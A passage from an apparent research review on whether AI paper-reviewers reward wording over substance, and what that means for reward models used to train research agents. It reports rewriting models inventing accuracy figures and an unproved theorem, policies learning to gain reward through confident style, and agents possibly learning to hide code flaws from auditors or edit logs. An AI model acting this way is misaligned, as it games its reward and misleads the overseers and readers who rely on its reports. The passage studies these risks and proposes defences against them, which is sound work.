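The results depend heavily on the rewriting model. Scores rose by an average of 0.38 points when Opus changed all six features at once, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. Reviewers mostly ranked two opposite versions in the same order, but Claude Sonnet 5 usually scored both below the original.

Repeated rewriting brought diminishing returns. Under ordinary review instructions, Opus's rewrites raised scores by an average of 0.29 points after one round and 0.41 after two, and a third round added little. GPT-5.5's rewrites raised them by only 0.08 points after three rounds. Giving the rewriter an AI review between rounds worked no better than rewriting twice without one.

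These limits may not apply to training. In the repeated rewrites, the model followed the same instructions each time and got no feedback on which changes had raised the score. During training, a policy learns which changes raise the score given by the particular reviewer that supplies its reward. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, report a larger average gain, 1.21 points, from repeated revision guided by the reviewer's feedback with the evidence held fixed.

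### Did the science stay the same?

A higher score can be attributed to the wording only if the rewriter didn't change the research, and researchers checked this more carefully in some studies than in others.

| Study | Check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Reading five rewritten papers with large gains | Changes in the other papers |
| Hatzel and colleagues | A language model approved each edit | Errors that the checking model shares with the editor |
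| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Measures of similarity and factual consistency for all 504 papers | A changed number, or a claim weakened by hedging |
| Li and colleagues | Software compared citations, labels, code and similar elements with the original | Changed values in tables or text |

When Baumann and colleagues read rewritten papers, they found mostly stylistic changes, but also some invented science. One paper gained a section of made-up accuracy figures for an experiment nobody had run, and another gained a theorem without a proof. The average score gain of 0.45 is therefore not purely an effect of wording. The rewrites also added more hedging words than they removed, which would have lowered scores in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' test, so some other change must have more than offset it.

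Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked their rewrites most thoroughly. Of the sentences they matched between the rewrites and the originals, 57% to 80% were identical. A program that tests whether two texts agree on the facts scored the rewrites between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, with the cautious versions lowest. Removing the hedging and emphatic words raised the cautious versions' score from 0.895 to 0.935. Whether the remaining difference matters is partly a philosophical question, because "the method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy", even if the data are the same.

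### Clear writing as a merit

A reviewer may be right to give a better-written paper a higher score. The best evidence for this comes from *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which searched for a set of review criteria that predicts a paper's citations a year after publication. A language model then revised papers to score higher on those criteria without changing the results. Raters who had doctorates or were working towards them compared the original and revised versions of 364 papers, three raters per paper, without knowing which was which. At least two of the three raters preferred the revised version for 79% of papers, and individual raters preferred it 74% of the time.

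A reward based on predicted citations can produce writing that people prefer. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether the revised papers would get more citations. They also couldn't guarantee that the science was unchanged, although their software blocked edits to the tables of results.

Human reviewers also respond to style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a small experiment in which people gave the same research lower ratings when its abstract used less native-like English. The AI reviewers had no significant preference of this kind, so they may be fairer than people in this respect.

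Clarity doesn't explain all of the AI reviewers' preferences, though. In Li and colleagues' study, simpler or more complex language hardly affected scores. Changes in the overall score also had little connection with changes in the presentation score. For most reviewers, the overall score changed along with the scores for the paper's contribution or soundness. The reviewers apparently judged the research itself to be better, not just the writing.

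### Small gains during training

A difference of half a point out of 10 can have a large effect on training because GRPO rescales the score gaps within each group. If a policy's drafts about the same experiment differ in score only because some sound more confident, the wording determines the whole update, and training makes the policy's writing more confident without teaching it anything about experiments.

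The pressure to adopt the reviewer's preferred style weakens once all the drafts use it, because it no longer distinguishes them. By then, the drafts have also become less varied. Baumann and colleagues found that the similarity of papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529, or 6.5%, after a single rewrite. That measure reflects wording as well as ideas, so it doesn't show that the research itself became more uniform. But if an agent described strong and weak results with the same confidence, readers would lose a useful sign of how strong each result is.

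None of these studies trained a policy, so the size of the effect after thousands of updates is unknown. Training would probably produce larger gains than the single rewrites did, because the rewriters had little or no chance to learn what their reviewer rewarded.

### Stricter instructions and varied reviewers

The simplest remedy is to tell the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changes the scientific assessment. Li and colleagues tested instructions that did this and also required concrete evidence for high scores. The average score fell by 1.36 points, but the reviewers were no less sensitive to rewriting. The score gap between rewrites that emphasized evidence more and those that emphasized it less grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points. Lowering every score by the same amount also makes no difference to GRPO, which uses only the differences between scores within a group.

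Using several reviewers helps only when their preferences differ. When GPT-5.5 changed all six features at once, some reviewers raised their scores and others lowered them, so under ordinary instructions the average over all five rose by only 0.02 points. When Opus did the same, all five raised their scores and the average rose by 0.29, so a developer who used that average as the reward would still be rewarding the new wording.

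Another option is to rewrite every draft in neutral prose before scoring it, as Gu and colleagues did for research ideas.

### Checking the code and data

There is better evidence for giving the reviewer more than the paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether language models could find four kinds of hidden flaw in the work of AI scientist systems, such as reporting only the most favourable results. The models did about as well as chance with the paper alone, and much better on all four when they also had the code and experiment logs. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) puts the accuracy at 53.7% for the paper alone and 81.5% with the additional records, on a balanced set of cases where guessing would score 50%.

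This would make a large difference to a reward. Suppose an agent writes one sound draft and one flawed draft, and the auditor is equally accurate on both kinds. At 53.7% accuracy, it would pass the sound draft and reject the flawed one 29% of the time, and do the reverse 21% of the time. At 81.5%, the figures would be 66% and 3%. In the remaining cases, both drafts would get the same verdict and the policy would learn nothing from it.

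Scientists have seen the same benefit in AI reviews of published papers. One expert in Kim and colleagues' study wrote that an AI reviewer had found a bias in the code that nobody could have found from the manuscript alone.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that even the best models find only 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code, and that a simulation can run without errors while solving the wrong equations. An agent trained against such an auditor might also learn to write code whose flaws are harder to spot, but these tests didn't examine that. The developer would at least have to record the logs automatically, where the agent can't edit them.

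Macharla Vasu and colleagues recommend testing AI reviewers on rewritten papers before relying on them. During training, a developer could repeat the test on the agent's drafts by comparing each draft's score with that of a neutral rewrite. If rewriting lowers the scores of recent drafts more than it lowered those of early ones, the agent has probably been learning to write in a style the reviewer scores highly.
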